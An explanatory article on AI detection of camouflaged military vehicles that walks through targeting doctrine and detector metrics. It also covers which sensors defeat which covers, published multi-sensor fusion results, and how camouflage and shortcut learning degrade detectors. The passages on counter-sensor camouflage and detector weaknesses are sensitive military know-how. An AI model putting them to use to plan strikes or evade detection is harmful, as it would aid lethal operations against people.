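# AI detection of camouflaged vehicles and human approval of the strikes it prompts

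## What happens between a machine's detection of a hidden vehicle and a strike?

Camouflage makes soldiers, vehicles and equipment hard to see or recognise. Armies cover their vehicles with nets or branches, paint them to match the terrain and wrap them in material that holds back heat. Since the late 2010s, they have also used machine vision, software that picks out objects in images, to search drone and satellite footage for an enemy's camouflaged vehicles. Most armed forces that do this say a person must approve any resulting strike.

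Suppose a drone films a self-propelled howitzer under netting at the edge of a wood. The howitzer is an artillery gun on a tracked chassis that fires at targets many kilometres away. To the naked eye, it looks like a patch of slightly odd texture among the trees. Software draws a box around the patch and labels it "howitzer". This is a cue, a machine's notice to a person that an object of interest may be at a given place. Much work remains before a strike, and the value of the human approval depends on who does that work and how carefully.

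### From find to assess

The US military divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense's manual of joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), gives the fullest public account of them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, the Pentagon updated the manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the public can still read only the 2018 text. That text describes the tasks but mostly leaves open whether a person or a machine performs them.

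In the find step, a sensor picks up something that merits a closer look. Staff can discard it, put it on a no-strike list, pass it to the slower process for planned targets, treat it as a potential target for quick action, or keep looking because they do not yet know what it is. Software helps them most at this step, because drones produce far more video than people can watch. The Military.com article *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* describes how Project Maven, which brought object recognition to US drone video from 2017, divided the work so that algorithms would make the first pass and analysts would confirm what the algorithms highlighted. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, reports that algorithms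 in Ukraine's video system also rank the incoming streams by visible activity, while people still do most of the classifying and logging. For the howitzer, the person only has to decide at this point whether the box over the netting deserves a second look.

To fix the howitzer, operators point more sensors at the spot, perhaps a zoom lens or a second drone. Software can calculate coordinates from the data the drone records with each image, and people compare the picture with any other information they have. This step should yield a location precise enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the target will remain exposed, and what the manual calls positive identification. That identification may be based on visual evidence, the target's electronic emissions, or "friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded query.

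Software is well suited to tracking, which consists largely of keeping the box on the same object from one frame to the next. A person decides which sensors can be spared for it. If the howitzer drives into the wood and the track breaks, the manual requires the crew to return to the fix step and possibly the find step, because the vehicle that comes out on the far side ten minutes later may be a different one.

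The decision to attack comes in the step the manual calls "target". Staff first validate the howitzer by checking it against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted sites. They estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, choose a weapon and clear the area of friendly forces. Then someone with the authority approves or refuses the engagement. Software can help with the estimates and options, but the commander remains responsible whatever tool the staff used. The unpublished 2026 edition repeats this point, judging by the passages Bloomberg quotes.

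During the engage step, the order goes to the crew or unit with the weapon, which must receive and understand it. The manual also requires combat identification, a characterisation of the object accurate enough to support the decision to fire, before and throughout the attack. If a civilian van pulls up beside the netting, the crew should stop the attack. On some weapons, software controls the final part of the flight. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles before it dives, could pursue a target the operator had selected even after the data link failed. Nobody could then call off the attack if the van appeared.

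Assessment begins with an estimate of the damage. Software can compare images from before and after the strike to show that something changed, but a person still has to judge whether the burnt object was actually a howitzer. The manual generally advises against recommending further attacks based on this initial estimate, though a confirmed miss may justify another strike.

Many strikes will have fewer than six chances for a second thought, because the manual lets staff run the six steps in parallel. Where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, as an armed drone above the howitzer would, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, and the rest may follow with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

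### Why the label does not settle the matter

The label "howitzer" on the screen raises three separate questions: whether an object is there (detection), what kind of object it is (classification), and which side it belongs to and whether the other side may lawfully attack it (identification).

Automatic target recognition, the military name for this software, covers the first two. CSIS describes a cycle in which the system detects an object, classifies it, for example as a vehicle, a person or a structure, and then tracks it. The cycle does not establish who owns the object, which an image may not show. Russia and Ukraine both use the 2S3, a Soviet-designed howitzer, and a captured gun looks the same after capture as before. A detector could therefore label every 2S3 at the front correctly without helping its user tell friend from enemy. To learn whose gun it is, staff need evidence from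 outside the image, such as a map of their own units' positions, the direction in which the gun has been firing, or a radio intercept.

Even if a detected howitzer is the enemy's, it may be a dummy or a wreck that its crew abandoned last month. It may stand so close to an inhabited farmhouse that the expected civilian harm rules out the only weapon in range. The crew may be trying to surrender. Under US doctrine, staff deal with such matters separately from positive identification, when they validate the target and estimate collateral damage. NATO's 2021 targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, makes the same distinction for planned targets, stating that identifying something as a potential target does not settle what means, if any, a commander may lawfully use against it. It also calls for legal advisers to be involved from the discovery of a target through to its engagement.

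A reviewer who confirms that the box drawn by the machine contains a howitzer has checked the classification. This check is useful, but it covers the part of the judgement that the machine had already attempted.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe the human role as in, on or out of the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must act before the weapon uses force. The operator sees the howitzer that the software has boxed, selects it and orders the attack. With a human on the loop, the drone would select the howitzer and begin its attack run while the operator watched, able to abort. With a human out of the loop, someone would send the drone to search the wood for artillery, and nobody would supervise what it struck.

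The US Department of Defense uses other terms in its policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two and roughly matches "on the loop". The categories depend on how the target is selected, so a drone that steers itself into the howitzer with its radio jammed is still semi-autonomous if a person picked that howitzer beforehand.

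It is not always clear what the directive's phrase "specific groups" covers. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, only for the tanks to scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The hardware alone does not determine a weapon's category either. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each engagement. If the company's account of how its customers use the drone is right, a rule of procedure keeps a human in the loop of a machine that could work without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums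 have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, so other countries need not share any of these categories.

Much of the software that finds vehicles consists of decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people but do not release weapons. If everyone operating such a system left, it would keep listing howitzers but no strike would follow, whereas an autonomous weapon already searching a wood would still attack.

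CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) rejects this separation. It argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whichever drone or missile carries the explosive. The argument for keeping the distinction is that a person still makes a choice after the software lists targets and before a weapon is launched. The value of that choice depends on what information the person receives. The Military.com article raised this issue about an Air Force contract for recognition software small enough to run on board an aircraft or satellite. It said that if the images stay on the machine, the human would at best approve the algorithm's assessment, without being able to review the data behind it. Someone who receives only a grid reference and the word "howitzer" can formally select the target but has no evidence on which to reject it.

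These definitions may soon change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. In the passages that Bloomberg quotes, the revised targeting manual describes current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", and future systems, in which AI would initiate them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

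### What the operator sees

The software that produces the cue is a detector, a model trained on images in which people have marked the objects by hand. For each object it detects, it outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The howitzer might appear as a rectangle with "howitzer, 0.62" beside it. Somebody has set a threshold, and the screen doesn't show detections that score below it. The operator would see the howitzer marked if the threshold were 0.5, but would see only trees if it were 0.7.

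A score of 0.62 means a 62 per cent chance that the object is a howitzer only if somebody has calibrated the detector, so that about six in ten of all boxes scored around 0.6 are right. An uncalibrated score can be badly off. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an early target-recognition model that had learned to recognise a missile from one angle. From a different angle it was right only 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data. His figures come from remarks reported in the Military.com article, not from a published test.

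### Counting what the detector gets right

Precision and recall describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. Suppose a set of images contains 100 vehicles, and the detector draws 90 boxes, 63 of them around vehicles. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, which is 63 out of 90, or 0.70, because the other 27 surround something else. Recall is the share of vehicles that the detector found, which is 63 out of 100, or 0.63, because it missed 37.

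Moving the threshold improves one ratio and worsens the other. The middle row repeats the example, and the other two rows are invented to show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Boxes shown | Right | Wrong | Vehicles missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 90 | 63 | 27 | 37 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Low | 160 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

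A precision figure means little without the recall at the same threshold, because a detector that reports only the detections it is most confident in can have high precision while missing most of the vehicles.

Testers count a detector's box as correct only if its label matches and it sits in roughly the right place. They measure placement by overlap, which is the area the detector's box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover together. If the howitzer fills a square of ten by ten pixels, a box of the same size placed two pixels too far to the right shares 80 pixels with it and together they cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. If the box is four pixels off, they share 60 pixels and cover 140, so the overlap drops to 0.43. A common minimum is 0.5, so the second box would count as a false detection and the howitzer as missed, although an analyst who glanced at the screen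 would have found it. On small objects, strict scoring can therefore understate how useful a cue is to a person, though a weapon that steers by the box has less room for error.

Mean average precision, or mAP, combines all this into one number, the figure quoted most in research papers. Testers take one class, say howitzers, and rank the detector's boxes from the highest score to the lowest. If there are four howitzers and five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are right, they calculate the precision up to each correct box, which is 1 out of 1, then 2 out of 2, then 3 out of 4. The fourth howitzer, which the detector never found, counts as zero. The average of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0 is 0.69, the average precision for howitzers. If the figure for trucks is 0.89, the mean over the two classes is 0.79. Stricter versions repeat the calculation with overlap requirements that rise from 0.5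 to 0.95 and average the results, which lowers the number.

mAP has two drawbacks for an operator. It averages over every threshold, but the operator works at only one. It also averages over classes, so good results on trucks in the open can offset poor results on howitzers under nets.

### A missed vehicle and a wrongly flagged object

All these measures concern two kinds of error, which harm different people. If the detector misses the howitzer, the gun stays in action and shells the troops looking for it. If the detector mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a howitzer, the strike may kill a farmer. If it flags a wreck, the attacker wastes a munition and shows the enemy where to place another wreck as a decoy.

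Human approval gives people a chance to catch the tractor error but not the missed howitzer. The tractor has to pass through the fix step, validation and combat identification, and somebody could notice the mistake at any of them. The howitzer passes through none of them, because without a cue there is nothing to approve. Only a person watching the footage independently can find it, and software that ranks the video streams may make that less likely. In the Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, feeds over relatively empty fields go to the back of the queue, and a field with a well-hidden gun that is not firing looks empty.

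## Which sensors can reveal a camouflaged vehicle?

In an ordinary camera image, a howitzer under netting looks like part of the woods because the net reflects visible light much as leaves do. But the net, the leaves and the gun's steel differ in how they reflect infrared light, polarize light, give off heat and return radar pulses. Each kind of sensing, or modality, measures one of these properties, so a cover that works against one modality can be useless against another.

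### Reflected light

The eye and an ordinary camera detect light with wavelengths of about 400 to 780 nanometres. In that band, a net only has to match the colour of the surroundings and break up the vehicle's outline. Matching the surroundings in near-infrared light, just beyond red, is harder. *Multi-dimensional camouflage against VIS-NIR hyperspectral, MIR intensity, and MIR polarization imaging* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the features a cover must copy to pass as a leaf: a small peak of reflectance in the green, a steep climb just beyond the red to a high plateau, and dips further out at the wavelengths that water absorbs. Cut branches have the right spectrum at first, but the water dips fade as they dry.

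A multispectral camera records several bands separately, and a hyperspectral camera records many narrow ones, so software can compare an object's whole reflectance curve with that of real leaves. Qin and colleagues compared a commercial camouflage cloth with vegetation in this way. By one of their three measures of similarity, the dark green parts of the cloth passed as plants between 400 and 900 nanometres. Between 1,000 and 2,500 nanometres, the whole cloth stood out. The team chose the similarity thresholds and was comparing the cloth with its own material, so the result is better evidence of the wavelengths at which ordinary cloth fails than of how often it fails.

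The most useful band also depends on the ground. At the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, Hupel and Stütz (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery*, laid out nets, tarpaulins, artificial turf and people in uniform, and flew a drone over them in spring, summer and autumn. They compiled 853 captures in bands from visible light to thermal infrared. They point out that a band which exposes a target on grass may fail on gravel. To compare bands, they scored how visible a target is in each:

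visibility = (μT − μB)² × (1 − 2σT)² × (1 − 2σB)²

Here μT and μB are the average brightness of the target and the background on a scale from 0 to 1, and σT and σB are the standard deviations of their pixel values. If the target averages 0.6, the background averages 0.4 and both are uniform, the score is 0.04. If both are mottled, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score drops to about 0.005, although the average contrast is the same. A net with a broken pattern lowers the score in this way when it is in front of dappled leaves. Hupel and Stütz caution that scores between the extremes may not match what a person would notice.

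In *MCOD*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether spectral bands beyond ordinary colour help software find camouflaged objects. They collected 1,527 eight-band images of such objects in parks, gardens, grass and paved roads, then used 1,027 to train models that trace an object's outline and the other 500 to test them. All four models scored higher on the F-measure with all eight bands than with ordinary colour images. The F-measure combines precision and recall for the pixels that a model assigns to the object. One of the stronger models rose from 0.553 to 0.654, and the weakest rose from 0.149 to 0.386.

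Li and colleagues state that the extra bands helped under all eight of the difficult conditions they defined, such as small objects and overexposure. But in their table, one model's score for matching the object's structure fell from 0.661 to 0.651 in uneven light. The benchmark covers camouflaged objects in general, and the average object would fill a square of about 65 pixels a side, which is fairly large for a vehicle in drone footage.

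### Polarization

A polarization camera can make smooth paint, glass and flat metal stand out even when their colour matches the background. Sunlight vibrates in all directions perpendicular to its path, but after it reflects at a slant from a smooth surface, one direction dominates and the light is partly polarized. The camera detects this by comparing the scene's brightness through filters set at several angles. Leaves and soil are rough, so they reflect light from many tiny facets at once, and the different polarizations largely cancel out.

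Camouflage nets are rough too. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), the fullest test of combined sensors discussed here, Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that common camouflage fabrics and nets may weaken the contrast. Viewing angle also matters. Qin and colleagues measured stronger infrared polarization from metal-like surfaces as the view became more slanted, so a drone directly above a vehicle may get a weaker signal than one off to the side.

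### Heat

Thermal cameras record the radiation that objects emit, so they need no sunlight. They usually work at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 14 micrometres, which pass well through air. According to *Whole-infrared-band camouflage with dual-band radiative heat dissipation*, the radiation from a perfect emitter rises with the fourth power of its surface temperature, measured from absolute zero. A warm engine deck therefore appears bright against cool grass.

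A cover can hide a warm vehicle by insulating it, so that the outer surface stays cool, or by having a low emissivity. Emissivity is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that a surface gives off at the same temperature. Qin and colleagues made a material with an emissivity of 0.7. At 62 °C it emits about as much radiation as a perfect emitter at 35 °C, because 0.7 × 335⁴ is close to 308⁴, with temperatures in kelvins. This could conceal a hull warmed by the sun, but an exhaust pipe gets far hotter.

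Emissivity also explains why the thermal detector in the study by Wang and colleagues missed a metal tank. Metals typically have an emissivity of about 0.05 to 0.3 and reflect much of the infrared radiation that hits them. Most of the radiation the camera receives from bare metal may therefore come from the surroundings, so the tank can blend in even if its temperature is different. Real tanks may be easier to detect because their engines produce heat and they are usually covered in ordinary paint, which emits heat well. The study gives only one example of a missed metal tank and no miss rate, so it does not show that thermal cameras usually overlook them.

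Some published "thermal" results come from images that contain no information about temperature. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) converted ordinary drone photographs to grey and then recoloured them to resemble thermal images. Their detector reached an mAP of 0.680 on the recoloured images and 0.603 on the grey ones.

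### Radar

Radar supplies its own illumination, and its pulses pass through cloud and rain. Synthetic-aperture radar collects echoes from many points along the path of an aircraft or satellite and combines them as though one very large antenna had received them. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains that the larger effective antenna gives a sharper image. Vehicles tend to appear bright because metal reflects radio waves strongly. *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (2020) notes that sharp edges that meet like the inside corner of a box produce especially strong echoes.

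Longer radar waves penetrate vegetation better but produce coarser images, according to *A Genealogy of Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2025). Commercial radar satellites such as those of ICEYE and Capella use the X-band, whose short wavelength of about three centimetres gives fine detail. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) used the longer L-band because it reaches deeper into a forest than the intermediate C-band. But its L-band images had pixels 25 metres wide, so a howitzer would occupy only part of one pixel.

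Some low-frequency radars use waves several metres long to search for vehicles under trees. *The use of radar for object detection in vegetated regions* describes their military purpose as finding moving or stationary forces under foliage. Researchers have used test images from one such radar, Sweden's CARABAS II, for years. Each image shows a pine forest with 25 military vehicles of three sizes, according to *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022). *2-D Rayleigh Autoregressive Moving Average Model for SAR Image Modeling* (2022) reports a method that found 24 of the vehicles in one image and raised five false alarms. That is a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.83.

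These are impressive figures, but the testers had spaced the vehicles evenly, about 50 metres apart, to make them easier to identify. Power lines produced echoes much like those of the vehicles. The radar could separate objects only if they were about 2.5 to 3 metres apart, so a seven-metre vehicle would span about three image cells. An analyst would learn that something metallic was under the trees, but would struggle to tell a howitzer from a timber lorry.

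Camouflage against radar either absorbs the waves or scatters them away from the receiver, as *Hierarchical visible-infrared-microwave scattering surfaces for multispectral camouflage* explains. Its effect depends on the radar's frequency. The Swedish manufacturer Saab claims that its net lets selected radio frequencies through so that the crew can communicate, while protecting against the higher frequencies that radars use, according to Popular Science's *Saab says it has solved a modern camouflage conundrum*. A radar working at one of the permitted frequencies might detect a vehicle under such a net, though Popular Science considers an enemy less likely to search at those frequencies.

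### How three detectors reach one decision

No single type of sensor works against every cover and background, so Wang and colleagues combined three. They mounted polarization, 25-band near-infrared and thermal cameras on a drone and collected 3,726 sets of synchronized images, with one image from each camera in every set. The targets were scale models in five classes: metal tank, plastic tank, metal missile vehicle, plastic missile vehicle and jeep. The backgrounds included woodland, grass, bare ground and urban areas.

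The targets were tiny, and their average share of the polarization image ranged from 0.0139 per cent for a jeep to 0.0305 per cent for a metal missile vehicle. The camera's images are 2,448 by 2,048 pixels, so these shares correspond to about 700 and 1,530 pixels, or squares of 26 and 39 pixels a side. The thermal camera has larger pixels. By the lens and pixel sizes given in the study, the same models would be only about 9 to 13 pixels across in the thermal image.

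The fusion rule has four steps:

1. A separate detector searches each camera's image, and any box that scores at least 0.1 goes forward.
2. Software maps all the boxes onto the polarization image, using a geometric conversion that the researchers calculated beforehand. It enlarges very small boxes to allow for alignment errors.
3. It pairs overlapping boxes from two cameras if they have the same class label, then looks for an overlapping box from the third camera.
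4. It accepts the target if at least two cameras contributed a box. If only one did, it accepts the target only when that box scores above 0.75.

If the system had been trained on howitzers, the polarization detector might mark our gun with a score of 0.40 and the thermal detector might mark the same place with 0.30. Because the two boxes match, the rule accepts the target despite the low scores. It then averages them, giving the higher one more weight. With the simplest weighting in the paper, the result is (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.30) ÷ (0.40 + 0.30), or 0.36. An operator whose screen hides detections below 0.5 would still not see this one.

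If the near-infrared detector also marks the gun, with a score of 0.20, the average falls to 0.32, even though three sensors now support the detection. The fused score is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

If only the thermal detector marks the gun, the rule accepts the target at a score of 0.80 and rejects it at 0.60. The rule can also reject a vehicle that two detectors have found. If one labels it "metal tank" and the other "plastic tank", the boxes do not count as a match, and each needs a score above 0.75 to be accepted on its own.

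When Wang and colleagues switched off the second step, which enlarges small boxes, mAP fell from 0.827 to 0.260. An alignment error of a few dozen pixels can move a 26-pixel box completely off its target, though it hardly matters for a large object.

### What fusion gained

Wang and colleagues compared the rule with using each camera alone and with a simpler method that stacks all the images and gives them to one detector.

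| Images used | mAP at 0.5 overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 0.772 | 0.917 | 0.616 |
| Thermal | 0.731 | 0.873 | 0.522 |
| Near-infrared bands | 0.757 | 0.923 | 0.586 |
| All three, stacked | 0.783 | 0.921 | 0.636 |
| All three, fusion rule | 0.827 | 0.899 | 0.704 |

Out of 100 targets, the fusion rule would find about 70, with around eight false boxes. Polarization alone would find 62, with about six false boxes. Wang and colleagues credit the rule with suppressing false alarms as well as finding more targets. It does suppress them compared with pooling the boxes from all three detectors, which gave a precision of 0.460 at its best setting, but the polarization and near-infrared detectors each had slightly higher precision on their own than the fused system.

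Three more elaborate published fusion methods, which merge the images inside the neural network, scored between 0.734 and 0.771, and none beat polarization alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to imperfect alignment between the cameras. Their own rule is fast enough for live video, taking 16 milliseconds per set of images on a computer small enough for the drone to carry.

It is unclear how well these scores would hold up elsewhere. The team used four fifths of its samples for training and the rest for testing, but does not say whether the same flights or locations appeared in both sets. If neighbouring frames from one flight did, the detectors were partly tested on scenes they had already seen in training, which would inflate the scores. The team also chose the final version of each detector using a validation set that it does not describe. Li and colleagues, by contrast, say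 they checked their split by hand to prevent leakage between sets.

One smaller problem is that the polarization detector scores 0.772 in one table and 0.738 in another, with no explanation. That difference of 0.034 is nearly as large as the 0.044 by which the fusion rule beats simple stacking. Another is that the test images contain about one class of target each on average, judging by the counts for the whole dataset, whereas a reconnaissance drone films mostly empty ground. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between scale models and real vehicles, and warn that motion blur, changing light and fog may reduce performance on faster aircraft.

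They also tested the rule on MID-1K, a public set of indoor images of people, and report a mAP of 0.588, against 0.531 for the best earlier method. However, the printed figures for the earlier methods cannot be right, because all of them are higher under the strict overlap requirement than under the loose one, and any box that meets the strict requirement also meets the loose one. If the two columns were swapped, the best earlier method scored 0.631 and the new rule has no lead.

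### Can one cover defeat several sensors?

Wang and colleagues assume in their design that camouflage cannot remove reflectance, heat and polarization cues all at once. The material from Qin and colleagues at Zhejiang University casts doubt on that assumption. Its bottom layer contains a green chromium compound and a water-holding salt that together imitate a leaf's spectrum. A mesh of silver nanowires above it reduces heat emission but lets visible and near-infrared light through. The top layer, a rough plastic film, scrambles the polarization.

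In outdoor tests, the material's reflectance was 96.9 per cent similar to that of the vegetation behind it. When the researchers placed it over an 80 °C heater in a model vehicle, the covered patch looked about as cool as the background to a thermal camera and showed little polarization. In their commentary *Nanostructural engineering presents an opportunity for next-generation multi-dimensional camouflage*, Wei and Du (2026), physicists at another university, consider the approach effective against the three kinds of sensing combined.

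Qin and colleagues, however, measured polarization in the thermal infrared, while the Fuzhou camera measures it in visible light. The Qin team's samples covered patches of a model, but a crew would have to cover an entire howitzer, including its barrel and the hot parts around its engine. The material was not designed to defeat radar, and its conductive silver mesh may reflect radar pulses.

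## How does a detector learn to recognise vehicles, and how much does camouflage cost it?

Even with a better sensor, the software must learn to tell a howitzer from a hedge. It learns from labelled photographs rather than hand-written rules, so what it learns depends on which photographs its developers could find. Photographs of bare vehicles are much easier to find than photographs of hidden ones, so a detector may not process an image of a camouflaged howitzer until an army is already using it.

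### Training, step by step

Developers first collect images, and people label them by drawing a box around each vehicle and naming its type. Shuvo and colleagues, for example, used 1,700 drone images with more than 4,100 labels in seven classes, including artillery, tanks and soldiers. The developers then divide the images into training, validation and test sets.

Next they fit the model, which has a very large number of adjustable values called weights, to the training set. The training program runs a batch of images through the model, compares the resulting boxes and labels with the human ones, and calculates a "loss", a number that grows with the errors. Shuvo and colleagues' loss counted wrong class labels, badly placed boxes and mistakes about whether a region held any object at all. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the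 process on the next batch, many thousands of times. It also flips, crops and recolours the images to make them harder to memorise.

Developers usually take a model trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs and fine-tune it on their own images. The model already responds to edges and common shapes, so a couple of dozen photographs of each vehicle may be enough to get useful results.

If training goes on too long, the model can keep improving on its training images while getting worse on others. Developers therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, score each one on the validation set and keep the best.

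Finally, they run the chosen checkpoint on the test set, which they didn't use to fit or choose it. The test score is only as reliable as the separation between the sets. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. The standard split of ATRNet-STAR, a large public collection of radar images of vehicles, is nevertheless random.

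### Shortcuts and the tank legend

Training lowers the loss using any pattern in the images that helps predict the label, even one in the background. If every photograph of a howitzer in the training set came from one muddy firing range, mud would predict the label "howitzer" about as well as the gun would. A model that relied on such a clue, known as a shortcut, would score well on test photographs from the same range and badly on those from anywhere else.

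The most famous example of a detector learning the wrong feature is probably a myth. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The network perfectly sorted the photographs that the researchers had kept out of training, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. It had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days.

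Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of this story, which differ on almost every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the clue was cloud, time of day or how the film was developed. The earliest printed version in the collection, from 1992, is by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus and uses the word "legend". Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold the story in a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman found a set of tank images that looked like the original source, but ruled it out when he came across the 1992 version.

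The story may have grown out of a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks. He told the speaker that the picture with tanks was clearly sunny and the one without was cloudy, and suggested that the network had learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. Branwen suspects the talk was about early work on aerial photographs by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, whose processing removed differences in overall brightness anyway. According to Kanal, their method worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports, which would explain why no rebuttal appeared.

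Branwen concludes that the failure "probably never happened", and that a modern network is unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because developers even out brightness, vary their images and start from pre-trained models. Similar but milder failures have happened, though. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described a project that photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles instead of the insects.

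### Recognising vehicles with the vehicles removed

Pre-training did not prevent shortcuts in Shaya's experiments on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. MSTAR has been researchers' main benchmark for more than 25 years, and networks now identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. Shaya took a network pre-trained on photographs and blanked out the middle of every radar image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. After training on these frames, the network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

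That result proves only that the shortcut is available. A network shown just the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5 per cent, so one shown the whole image could in principle recognise vehicles without relying on the ground. To test whether relying on the ground harms recognition, Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. Shaya trained the network on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory, a town and a wood.

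| What the network saw | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new places, hiding the ground outside the square raised accuracy by eight points, so the ground was causing some of the network's errors. Whole-image accuracy had fallen by 74 points, so reliance on the ground accounts for only part of the drop. That part may be larger than eight points, because the square was 80 pixels across and the typical vehicle about 45, which left plenty of ground in view. Even so, much of what the network had learned about the vehicles themselves probably did not carry over to new terrain.

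Pre-training on more radar data did not make recognition reliable in new scenes. A model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images scored 79.2 per cent on the blanked MSTAR images, higher than the first network, but only 16.8 per cent in the new scenes.

Domain shift is a difference between the images a detector was trained on and those it is given in use. A new viewing angle alone can cause it. Shaya kept the number of training images constant and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

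The network did worse when its training images covered some vehicle types from more angles than others. With a 45-degree gap between the training and test angles, it recognised 22.4 per cent of vehicles when it had no training images of any type at the test angle. When it had such images for most types, it recognised only 9.0 per cent of vehicles of the remaining few types and misidentified most of them as types it had been trained on at that angle. An army's image library is likely to be similarly uneven, with images of its own vehicles from every angle but only a few of the enemy's newest gun.

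### What camouflage cost in the TNO test

Camouflage is a domain shift that the enemy creates on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how much camouflage reduces a detector's performance on ground-level photographs. Most of the team works at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence branch.

The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, and used another 150 to choose which saved version of the model to test. They could find camouflaged photographs of only seven of the types, including two self-propelled howitzers, the German PzH 2000 and the American M109, so they compared the detector's performance on 303 photographs of those seven types with camouflage and 190 without.

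The detector's mAP fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100 on the strict version of the measure. Each figure is the mean of three training runs, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.8 respectively, so the drop is far larger than random variation between runs would explain.

Foliage lowered the score the most, to 54.1 on 93 photographs. Netting lowered it to 60.4 on 141 photographs. The score was 75.4 on 69 photographs of vehicles under multispectral covers, which are also meant to hide them from sensors that work outside visible light.

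Stein and colleagues explain the difference by what each cover does to the vehicle's shape. Six of the seven types share the same general layout of barrel, turret, hull and tracks, so the detector has to tell them apart by details, such as the outline of the turret. Branches and nets physically hide those details and break up the silhouette. A multispectral cover changes the texture of the surface but leaves most of the edges and proportions visible. (Dazzle paint leaves the real edges uncovered too, but adds false ones.)

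The explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is uneven because the team found multispectral photographs for only four types, none of them a howitzer, and those four may be easier to tell apart. The test images came from the public web and mostly show vehicles at close range, so a score of 75.4 is weak evidence of how well the same covers would hide a gun from a thermal camera.

### Adding camouflage to the training images

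Training on camouflaged vehicles should help a detector recognise them, but photographs of them are scarce. Stein and colleagues made their own using Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, two models that edit pictures according to written instructions. The models added foliage, netting or multispectral covers to the training photographs, producing 1,080 edited images. Each image kept its original class label, while software drew new bounding boxes and people corrected them.

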